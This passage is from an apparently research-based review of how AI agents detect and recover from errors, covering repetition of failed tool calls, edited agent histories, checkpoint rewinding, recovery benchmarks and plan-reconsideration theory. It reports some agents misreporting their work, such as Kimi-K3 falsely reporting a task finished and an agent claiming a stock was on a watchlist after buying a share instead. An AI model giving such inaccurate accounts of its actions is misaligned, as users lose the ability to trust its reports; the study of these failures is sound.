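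$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o).$$

Here $C$ is the record before the attempt, $a$ is the failing call and $o$ is the error message. If the model learns from the failure, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. The average $G$ was negative for all six models. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and found that the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% afterwards.

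To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't show whether the call had worked. The models were still much more likely to repeat the call. By his calculation, 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the record, regardless of the message after it. Shortening the error message to just its category made almost no difference.

The models could read error messages. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, the errors pushed them slightly away from repeating the program that had failed, but the pull towards copying it was typically about 61 times as strong. In the terms used earlier, the contradicting feedback reached the models' judgement but had little influence on what they were likely to write.

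The 54% figure exaggerates how often an agent would get stuck, because it comes from comparing only four possible calls. Gumaan also checked what each model would write if it always chose the most probable next token. On average, the models would repeat the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43%, 41% and 27% for the three SmolLM2 models, 3% for one Qwen model, and zero for the other two models.

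The effect comes mainly from the text of the failed call, so the remedies that work deal with that text. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description naming the tool and the type of problem, this removed 76% of the effect and cut exact repeats to 2% or less for every model. Blocking the model from writing the same string again also works, although the model can still write a slightly different call with the same fault. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help, because the failed call stays in the context.

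An earlier analysis by Yang recommended deleting the failed attempt and trying again with a clean record. In Gumaan's tests, this was the worst option for repetition, multiplying exact repeats by 2.6 without changing task success. A model that always picks the most probable next token produces the same output from the same text, and deleting the failure restores the exact text that led to it. The record has to change after a failure, but it should change in some way other than keeping the failed call.

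It is uncertain whether these findings apply to large models. Within each family, the larger model had a weaker tendency to copy the failed call. On a line fitted to all six results, this tendency reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan presents this number mainly to warn against using it. Leaving out a single model moves the estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out.

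### A correct record of a world that is still wrong

A call that fails with an error message usually changes nothing in the world. Many of the more serious mistakes are calls that succeed, such as a mistaken order for 10 notebooks that the supplier accepts. Removing such a mistake from the agent's record is risky, because its effects remain in the world and the agent may no longer know about them. Yet harnesses routinely edit records, for example when they summarise a long conversation or pass a task from one agent to another.

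Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* by editing the record and the world separately. Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools to find the right item for each empty slot. The researchers took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had already put a wrong item into a slot and received confirmation. They saved the exact state of each task so they could restart it from the same point repeatedly.

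Two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, then took over each task with four versions of the record. The wrong item was in the grid every time. The score was the share of the next three unfinished or wrong slots that held the right item when the agent stopped. Pakhomov and colleagues call this "recovery", though it also counts slots that the first agent had not reached.

| Version of the record | What the agent reads | Score |
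|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The wrong choice and its confirmation | 50% |
| Neutral note | The same, followed by a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Truthful note | The same, followed by a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right item | 66% |
| Rewritten | The right item in place of the wrong one, as if the agent had chosen it | 44% |

Any extra message might change what an agent does, so the truthful note was compared with a neutral note of the same length, placed at the same point and also sent as a user message. The truthful note raised the score by 15 points over the neutral one. Rewriting the records lowered the score by 6 points compared with leaving them unedited, with filler text added to keep the two versions the same length.

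The loss from rewriting is harder to explain than the gain from the note. The rewritten record contains the right item, so an agent that simply copied what it read should have done better. Pakhomov and colleagues think that agents may use the record as a guide to what remains to be done, and so don't return to a slot that appears to be finished. But this would explain only the loss from the rewritten slot, about two of the six points. They have no explanation for the other four, which came from slots that the edit had not touched.

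Most of the benefit of the truthful note came from the answer it contained. Nearly 12 of the 15 points came from the slot that the note named. In a separate set of runs, a note that gave only the right item improved on the unedited record by 12 points, while the full note improved on it by 16. A note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right item had no detectable effect. A harness would need the right answer to write the full note, and it will seldom have that answer outside a test.

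Pakhomov and colleagues say that the truthful note and the false rewriting also differed in other ways. The note came from the user, left the wrong item visible and implied that there was work to do, while the rewriting appeared as the agent's own completed action. To separate the effects of these differences, they would also need to test a false note and a truthful rewriting. They limited agents to 24 steps, and 71% of runs used all of them, but the limit does not seem to have caused the result because the two edits already had very different effects after six steps.

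A further test comes closer to the question that Sinha and colleagues asked. The researchers returned to the same 319 tasks, put the right item into the grid, and again compared the unedited record with the rewritten one. The grid no longer contained the error, so if one recorded mistake was enough to cause others, removing it from the record should have helped. It didn't clearly help any of the three models tested. The score fell by 5 points for gpt-5.5 and by 7 for gpt-5.6-sol, and claude-sonnet-5's 2-point gain was within the margin of error.

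This is some evidence that a single old mistake does not make the models of 2026 perform worse, but the study did not repeat the running-total experiment. The researchers changed one mistake in a record that could contain hundreds of messages, whereas Sinha and colleagues changed up to all of the earlier answers. Also, other models had written the records, so gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 were not reading about their own mistakes.

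### When a receipt is wrong

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the state of the environment as well as the record. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications in which an agent writes code to carry out a request. They stopped each of 65 tasks just after the agent first changed the database, for instance by saving a draft email. The next agent then saw either the original success message or an error stating that no data had changed. Independently, the researchers set the database to its state either before or after the change. The table shows how often gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 completed the whole task, over 1,040 runs.

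| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| **Success message** | 28% (message false) | 49% (message true) |
| **Failure message** | 45% (message true) | 38% (message false) |

A success message cut the success rate from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, but raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present. The two true messages gave similar results, although one reported success and the other failure.

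A false success message can lead an agent to skip a step, and a false failure message can lead it to repeat one. On the tasks where the original change had added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added an exact copy in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In the stationery shop, such a copy would mean paying for the same notebooks twice.

After a success message, the agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present, so they must often have found out from the database that something was wrong. Even so, agents that received a false message finished far fewer tasks than agents that received a true one from the start.

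Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, bringing the total to eight. In seven of them, the effect of the message depended on the state of the database in the same way, though only six of these results passed the stricter statistical test they had planned to use. The exception was gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the message or the state of the database.

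The result is less certain than it looks in the table. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a brief confirmation, so the wording may account for some of the duplicates. The preregistered analysis program would not run, so the researchers had to rewrite it. They checked the new program against a second version, and re-running the recorded actions gave the same outcomes. A similar test on the grid task found a much weaker effect, about 4 points compared with 27 in AppWorld.

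The experiments cannot show how often records differ from the actual state of the world in practice, because the researchers created the mismatches themselves. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 changes that the agents were told had succeeded were in the database. The grid task gives more cause for concern, because in 393 of the 1,074 tasks that agents declared finished, the grid contained a wrong item that the agent had entered and a tool had confirmed. The confirmation showed only that the tool had saved the item, not that the agent had chosen the right one.

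### Moving the record and the world back together

If editing the record alone is dangerous, another option is to return the record and the world to an earlier point at the same time. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does this for agents working on files. At each decision it saves a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the text the agent has in front of it and $s_t$ is the contents of its working folder. An agent that seems to be stuck can ask for a list of checkpoints and choose one. It also writes a note about what it tried and what went wrong. The system restores the files, cuts the record back to the same checkpoint and adds the note.

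One task used to test AgentRewind involved repairing a software library for astronomical images and then making a catalogue. The folder included six deliberately damaged images, which the agent had to leave unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six images. When it continued from there, it could make new damaged images but not recover the originals. When it started again from scratch, it got the images back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 attempts succeeded. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, used the right setting and passed.

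Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. After each attempt, a checking program described the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure if the agent failed on the same requirement five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 88% with AgentRewind. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 51%.

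A simpler method produced more than half of this gain. It reset the files to their original state, cleared the record and gave the agent notes on its failed attempts. With this method GPT-5.4 completed 78% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 43%. The rest of the gain came from returning to a chosen point and keeping the good work done before it.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 retry 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It completed 15 of the tasks when it could rewind and 4 when it could not. They then switched off parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered.

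| What happens when GPT-5.4 rewinds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and record go back, and the agent keeps its note | 87.8% |
| Files go back and the agent keeps its note, but the record stays as it was | 65.9% |
| Files and record go back, but the agent has no note | 51.2% |
| Record goes back and the agent keeps its note, but the files stay as they were | 43.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |

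Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. When only the record was rewound, the agent read a description of the folder from before the changes, but the changes were still there. The same kind of mismatch harmed agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments. When the agent had no note, it returned to the same files and text that had led it to fail. GPT-5.4 was also set to always choose the most probable next token, so it was likely to repeat its decisions, as Gumaan's small models did after a clean restart.

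These tasks suited AgentRewind well because many involved operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, and the agent had a reliable checking program to show it when something was wrong. The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 74 of them with AgentRewind, 70 without it, and 63 when it restarted from scratch with notes.

AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's working folder. It cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. In the shop, it could restore a stock spreadsheet but not take back an email to the school or the £300 paid to the second supplier.

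Rewinding past a payment could make matters worse. The money would be gone and the notebooks on their way, but the agent's record would no longer show the order unless its note mentioned it. Like the agents that received a false failure message, it might then place the order again. If the order was a mistake, the agent would do better to keep it in the record and ask the supplier to cancel it, though the supplier may refuse.

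## How often agents notice and repair errors

Suppose the shop agent means to order 100 notebooks from the second supplier but types 10. To recover, it must first *detect* that something is wrong, perhaps because the receipt is for £30 instead of £300. It must then *locate* the cause in its own order rather than a mistake by the supplier, *choose* a repair, such as ordering 90 more, and *carry it out* before noon on Friday. An agent that got through each stage 80% of the time would recover from only 41% of its errors.

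*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates detection, location and correction in the same way for mathematics problems, where correcting an error only means writing a new answer. An agent has to correct an error through a further series of actions, so it can choose the right repair and still fail to complete it. Most tests of recovery do one or more of these stages for the agent, for example by telling it that an error has occurred.

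### Errors in ordinary runs

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) counted errors and repairs in runs where nobody had planted an error or offered help. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two benchmarks. In BFCL-v3, the agent handles a scripted series of requests that change an application's stored data. In τ²-bench, it serves a simulated customer and must follow a company's policies. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged each step that contained an explicit error and judged whether the agent later corrected it.

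| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps with an error | 16% | 29% |
| Wrong steps that the agent later repaired | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which it repaired all of them | 18% | 3% |

Li and Cai also give overall repair rates of 18.7% for steps and 14.2% for runs, but combining the two benchmarks obscures a large difference between them. The agent repaired individual errors about equally often on both. It rarely repaired every error in a τ²-bench run because those runs contained more errors. If an agent repairs each error with a probability of 18%, independently of the others, it will fully repair 18% of runs with one error and 3% of runs with two.

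A repair rate this low does little to slow the compounding of errors. Under the earlier formula, it would raise the success rate on a hundred-step task from 37% to 44%. The repair figures come from one small model and depend on another model's judgement of what counts as an error. They also combine all four stages, so they don't show whether the agent missed its errors or noticed them but failed to fix them.

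### Noticing that something is wrong

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether six models notice tool faults, using 1,920 trials. In some trials the tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a wrong value that looked normal. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If that false alarm rate also applies to the trials with faults, agents noticed about 88% of the error messages and 44% of the wrong values.

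In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked agents from a tool fault to its repair. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and they tested nine models on it, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some faults were silent, such as a negative stock count. Some affected only the first call, so the agent could try again. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop. The table shows how often agents that met a fault responded in one of these valid ways, after a prompt had warned them that tools might fail.

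| | Fault affects one call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a wrong value | 28% | 18% |

The same repair works whether or not the tool reports its fault, so the difference between the rows comes from detecting the fault. The difference between the columns comes mostly from choosing a repair, because the agent only has to try again after a temporary fault but needs a new plan for a permanent one.

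With the warning in the prompt, the models completed far more tasks that had silent faults. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong but only 6% when a tool returned wrong values. With it, the model completed 28% of tasks with temporary silent faults and 25% of those with permanent ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved from 7% to 43% with temporary faults and from 9% to 34% with permanent ones. Both models could therefore catch many silent faults that they missed without the warning.

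A warning doesn't always work, though. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a prompt that asked agents to check the result of every call did not close the gap between announced and silent faults. The ToolMaze prompt went further by outlining what to do about a fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes work by another team that attached notes to faulty results, naming the problem and the tools available for recovery. The notes raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

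An agent's own mistakes usually produce no error message, because the tool does exactly what the agent asked. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on desktop tasks across several applications. They knew the correct value at every step, so they could trace each failure to the first uncorrected mistake that caused it. They then restarted agents at points up to 25 steps after that mistake, without telling them anything was wrong.

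No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any starting point, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. One difficulty was that most errors became evident three or more steps after the mistake, and the median delay was 17 steps. Agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot of the original mistake was often gone, or about to go, by the time its effects showed. In one run, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on without it, and wrongly reported at step 43 that it had finished.

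These rates probably understate how often agents notice errors. Every error came from a failed run, so the test leaves out mistakes that agents caught and repaired immediately.

### Finding the cause

Locating an error is hard for researchers too, even when they have the complete trajectory. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to find where and why long runs fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics.

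As tasks grew longer, success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions in web tasks, and later in operating-system and database tasks. Even a small extension made robot tasks much harder. Because an extension adds a different number of steps in each domain, these results don't give a common task length at which agents fail.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72% fell into four categories that concern the course of the run: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. The rest involved limited memory, false assumptions or forgetting an instruction that was still in the record. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider planning errors especially damaging because they often come early and affect everything that follows.

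Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs to check the categories. Their agreement was 0.61 on the κ scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 runs, was 0.84. This figure may be higher because the model matched that person's way of using the categories. The categories also overlap, since an agent can make a bad plan because it forgot a constraint. The labels can support a broad claim that planning failures are common, but they are much weaker evidence about why a particular run failed.

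Hu and colleagues had better evidence for their diagnoses because they could compare each step with a known correct value. They attributed 57% of the original mistakes to planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year. Wrong clicks and similar slips were a minority.

### Finding another way

When an agent is told plainly that a tool is unavailable, it only has to find and use an alternative, without first detecting or locating the error. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hell or High Water* with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions using different functions, and none needed more than three reasoning steps. The researchers disabled a function the agent tried to use and left another solution open.

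Every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered fewer questions correctly when this happened. Searching the large library was part of the difficulty, but agents also lost accuracy when the prompt listed a fixed set of functions and they didn't need to search. They found it harder to form a backup plan when the list contained more irrelevant functions. When the researchers disabled every solution, some models recognised that the question had become impossible, while others kept trying until they ran out of turns.

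These models date from early 2025 or earlier. The 38% recovery rate for permanent, announced faults in ToolMaze indicates that newer models still have this weakness, although that benchmark uses different tasks.

### Taking over a failed run

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, tested all four stages together in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025). Its researchers had gpt-4o-mini attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over those runs, inheriting the changed files and the earlier actions.

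The five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks but 11.2% when they took over failed runs. The ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the original tasks, with 34.8%, but third at recovery. GPT-5 ranked first at recovery, though it scored only 20.2% on the original tasks.

Some of the drop may be due to harder tasks rather than inherited errors. The recovery test contains only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, which are likely to be harder than average even from a clean start. This selection could also have affected the ranking, which covers only five models.

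A second comparison avoids this problem because it varies only what the new agent can see. Agents did best when they inherited the changed files with no account of the earlier attempt, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. This can be reconciled with Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that rewriting an agent's history hurts, because their rewritten history gave a false account of the world, while Letta's best-performing agents had no account and could inspect the files themselves.

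### How much help an agent needs

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) came closest to measuring the stages one at a time. It collected 129 errors that open-weight models had made in τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld, the simulation of everyday applications. Twelve models took over immediately after these errors, with four levels of help. At the first level, they received no help. The second was a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake, so the model did not have to detect the error. The third identified the action, so the model did not have to locate it. The fourth explained the error and suggested a repair where one was known, so the model mainly had to carry it out.

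| Help | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

A complete recovery means the agent corrected the error without damaging anything else and finished the task. In τ²-bench, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error, follow the company's policies and avoid false claims. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest model in the study, was not run on AppWorld, so its figures cover 75 of the errors.

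In *SecondChance*, knowing that an action was wrong, or even which one, made no difference for most models. This seems to contradict *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which found that a brief explanation of a tool's fault turned most failures into successes and concluded that diagnosis was the main difficulty. But an explanation of what went wrong gives an agent more information than knowing which call was a mistake. The tasks also differed, since agents in *Beyond Function Calling* faced unreliable tools and those in *SecondChance* had to undo changes already made.

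The rates in the table are low partly because no agent could repair some of the errors. Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and classified the other 57 as unknown. In one of the unfixable cases, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The software could cancel the order but not remove it from the order book. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% of the fixable errors in τ²-bench and BFCL and completely recovered from 54% when it had a repair plan.

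Some models had a plan but did not act on it. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, gpt-oss-20b admitted the mistake to the customer in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs where an agent with a plan corrected the error, the agent later undid the correction.

An ordinary success score would miss many unrepaired errors. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the benchmark's own test left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

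### Whether stronger models recover better

Li reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest of three models was the worst at correcting its own errors. Each model solved 500 school mathematics problems and then reviewed the ones it got wrong, with no outside feedback. Self-correction without outside feedback is known to be unreliable, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count this unreliability among the field's important critical findings in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers.

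| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at first | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Corrected in one review | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Corrected within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

The result for a single review is weak, because DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors and 3 more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The difference after three rounds is too large to dismiss for that reason, but each model reviewed a different set of errors. DeepSeek-Chat had already solved the easier problems, so its remaining errors were probably harder to correct. Li similarly suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, but the evidence comes from the models' own classification of their mistakes.

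The detection scores also need care, because Li measured detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, presumably because solving a problem again can give the right answer even when the model has not detected an error in the first attempt. Li also states that all three models did worse when given hints about the error's location, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8 with a hint.

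To find out whether a stronger model recovers better than a weaker one, researchers have to give both the same errors. Dokme and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol the same 37 fixable errors, with three attempts at each. The table shows how often each model corrected them.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, no help | 0% | 50% |
| τ²-bench, location given | 2% | 70% |
| τ²-bench, repair plan | 54% | 91% |
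| BFCL, no help | 11% | 25% |
| BFCL, location given | 12% | 19% |
| BFCL, repair plan | 68% | 74% |

The newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, did better in every row. In its τ²-bench runs without help, GPT-5.5 corrected none of the errors but still passed the benchmark's own test 67% of the time, so it was not simply unable to do the work. GPT-6.1-sol passed 93% of the time. On τ²-bench, the two models differed more in unprompted repair than in ordinary success.

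This is the best evidence on a frontier model from late 2026, but it is narrow. The τ²-bench errors come from 14 tasks, all in telecom customer service. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed their results. The study included no commercial models from developers other than OpenAI. Both models inherited mistakes made by other models, so the comparison doesn't show how well either one notices its own.

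Neither success on ordinary tasks nor model size reliably predicts how well an agent recovers from errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks on a desktop benchmark from a fresh start, but Hu and colleagues found that it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. In *SecondChance*, Qwen3.5-35B recovered completely in 9% of its runs with a repair plan, compared with 2% for the older Qwen3-235B, which has more than six times as many parameters.

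Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models of different sizes on ToolMaze. A model with ten times as many parameters completed about 18 percentage points more of the fault-free tasks, but its recovery rate was only about 5 points higher. Six models from several developers are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

Training agents to recover from errors can improve their recovery without a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on about 8,600 runs in which an agent made a mistake, carried on for a while and then repaired it. They produced these runs by giving the agent hints about the error, then removed the hints before training. The share of errors that the model noticed in new tasks rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Its success rate on the desktop benchmark when it started tasks from the beginning also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% with three attempts at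 each task.

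## When a plan should be kept, repaired or dropped

An agent can fail by keeping a bad plan or dropping a good one, but calling either an error requires a standard for what the agent should have done. One possible standard, always switching to whatever option is best at that moment, is problematic because finding that option takes time and effort, and switching has drawbacks of its own.

### Why plans should resist reconsideration

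Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, began from the fact that people and robots take time to think. While an agent compares its options, the world may change and make the comparison out of date. A plan reduces how much the agent has to think. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and plan the rest of her day around it. She loses these benefits if she keeps reconsidering whether to go.

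In their design for an artificial agent, a filter discards options that conflict with the current plan. A second mechanism, the override, lets some of them through when they seem important enough. Letting an option through only makes the agent reconsider its plan, which it may still decide to keep. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes this reconsideration from revising the plan.

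Bratman and his co-authors use the example of Rosie, a robot sent to replace the picture tube of a faulty computer terminal, to show when reconsidering a plan is worth the effort. If Rosie arrives to find that someone has only turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning a knob takes far less work than fitting a tube. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, repair might be slightly better than replacement, but Rosie could spend more time working this out than the better choice would save. If there is a slightly better spare tube in the room, Rosie may do well to ignore it and get on to the next job, so passing over a better option is not always an error.

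No override gets every case right. Making an override more sensitive wastes time on comparisons that change nothing, while making it less sensitive misses good opportunities. Cariani adds that an override that always predicted the result of full deliberation would make the deliberation unnecessary. He quotes Bratman's earlier view that when people keep or reopen a plan without reflection, we should ask whether they acted from a reasonable general habit. Bratman later defended a restricted form of this test for people, but conjectured that an unrestricted form might suit the design of AI planners. If so, one bad run is weak evidence against an agent, since even a good habit sometimes gives a bad result.

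*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a reply to Bratman, argues that intentions can be stable without any such habit. Any system whose reasoning takes time must schedule that reasoning, so it will leave most of its intentions alone most of the time.

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions for ending it. An agent keeps a goal until it has achieved the goal, knows it is impossible, or finds it is no longer relevant. In the stationery shop, the agent would keep trying to supply the school until the notebooks arrived, no supplier could deliver in time, or the school cancelled. These conditions don't cover what the agent should do when the goal is still possible but has become very expensive.

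### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plan is partly an empirical question. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation to study this. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered its target when another hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. They expected the best strategy for reconsidering to depend on the environment.

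Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simpler version of Tileworld, with agents that reconsidered their plans at fixed times. A *cautious* agent reconsidered at every tick, a *bold* agent only after finishing what it was doing, and others after a set number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

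A small calculation shows why. Suppose that reviewing the plan costs the shop agent $c$, that an important change has probability $q$ of occurring in any hour, and that each hour spent on an outdated plan costs $v$. An agent that reviews its plan every $T$ hours will discover a change $T/2$ hours late on average. If changes are rare, its hourly cost is about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{qvT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{qv}}.$$

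If a review costs £1, changes happen about once every 50 hours, and each hour's delay in noticing a change costs £4, the agent should review its plan every five hours. If changes happen four times as often, it should review the plan every two and a half hours.

Cariani objects that an agent on a timer reconsiders regardless of what has changed. A robot on its way to a valuable hole can ignore a small one that appears nearby, but should stop to think about a much bigger one. He proposes that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough by some measure the agent can check with almost no effort. For the shop agent, that measure might be a supplier's price or delivery date.

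### The choice between repairing, replanning and giving up

Once an agent has reopened a plan, it has to decide how much to change. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes a mathematical rule for making this choice when a plan can no longer go ahead as it stands. The agent can repair the plan and keep what still works, make a new plan for the same goal, or abandon the goal. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI. Tewari proved the results and checked them on thousands of computer-generated cases, but did not test any agents.

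The rule uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of actions left in the plan |
| $d$ | Share of those actions that have broken or that depend, directly or indirectly, on one that has |
| $V$ | Value of the best plan now available, before costs |
| $W$ | Value of the outside option, such as giving up or handing the task to a person |
| $c_R(d)$, $c_P$ | Cost of working out a repair, and of working out a new plan |
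| $\Delta(d)$ | How much less the repaired plan is worth than the best new one |
| $\delta_R(d)$, $\delta_P$ | How far a repair, or a new plan, departs from the old plan, per remaining action |
| $\sigma$ | Cost of each unit of change to the people or agents who rely on the plan |

The value of each choice is then

$$U_R(d) = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n, \qquad U_P = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n, \qquad U_A = W,$$

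for repairing, replanning and abandoning. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *repair premium*:

$$\varphi(d) = [c_P - c_R(d)] + \sigma n[\delta_P - \delta_R(d)] - \Delta(d).$$

The first bracket is what the agent saves by working out a repair instead of a new plan. The second, multiplied by $\sigma n$, is what others save because a repair changes less. The formula subtracts the loss in quality from these savings. If $\varphi(d)$ is positive, repairing is better than replanning. The agent should abandon the goal when neither option is worth as much as $W$.

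Tewari assumes that repairs take more work, give less satisfactory results and cause more disruption as the damage spreads. The premium therefore falls steadily as $d$ rises. It crosses zero at most once, at a threshold $d^*$, so repair is better below $d^*$ and replanning is better above it. If $\sigma$ is high enough, the premium never becomes negative, and repair is better than replanning however bad the damage is.

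### A plan with ten steps

As an invented example, take a plan with $n = 10$ steps left. A new plan costs $c_P = 2$ to work out and has $\delta_P = 0.8$. For a repair, let $c_R = 2d$, $\Delta = 4d$ and $\delta_R = 0.4d$. The premium becomes

$$\varphi(d) = 2 - 6d + \sigma(8 - 4d).$$

If nobody else relies on the plan, $\sigma = 0$ and the threshold is $1/3$. If $\sigma = 0.25$, the premium is $4 - 7d$ and the threshold rises to $4/7$, or about 0.57. At $\sigma = 1$ the threshold reaches 1, so repair is always at least as good as replanning.

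How far the damage spreads depends on the shape of the plan. Tewari shows that if one randomly chosen action breaks, the expected number of affected actions is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n},$$

where $R$ counts the pairs in which one action depends on the other. In a fully serial plan, where every step needs the one before it, ten steps form 45 such pairs. An average break then affects 5.5 steps, so $d = 0.55$. If the steps are independent, a break affects only itself and $d = 0.1$. Two separate chains of five steps give 0.3. The table shows the value of repairing and replanning after an average break, with $V$ set to 10.

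| | Repair, $\sigma = 0$ | Replan, $\sigma = 0$ | Repair, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Replan, $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial plan | 6.7 | **8.0** | **6.15** | 6.0 |
| Independent steps | **9.4** | 8.0 | **9.3** | 6.0 |

The same broken step calls for a new plan when the plan is serial and nobody else relies on it (top left of the table), and for a repair in every other case. A tester who marked every new plan as a failure of commitment would therefore be wrong about the top-left case.

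Now suppose the agent can hand the task to a person, and this is worth $W = 7$. With $\sigma = 0$, it should still replan the serial plan, because replanning is worth 8. With $\sigma = 0.25$, repairing and replanning are both worth less than 7, so it should hand the task over. The goal is still achievable and someone still wants it, so Cohen and Levesque's agent would carry on unless it counted poor value as a reason the goal was no longer relevant.

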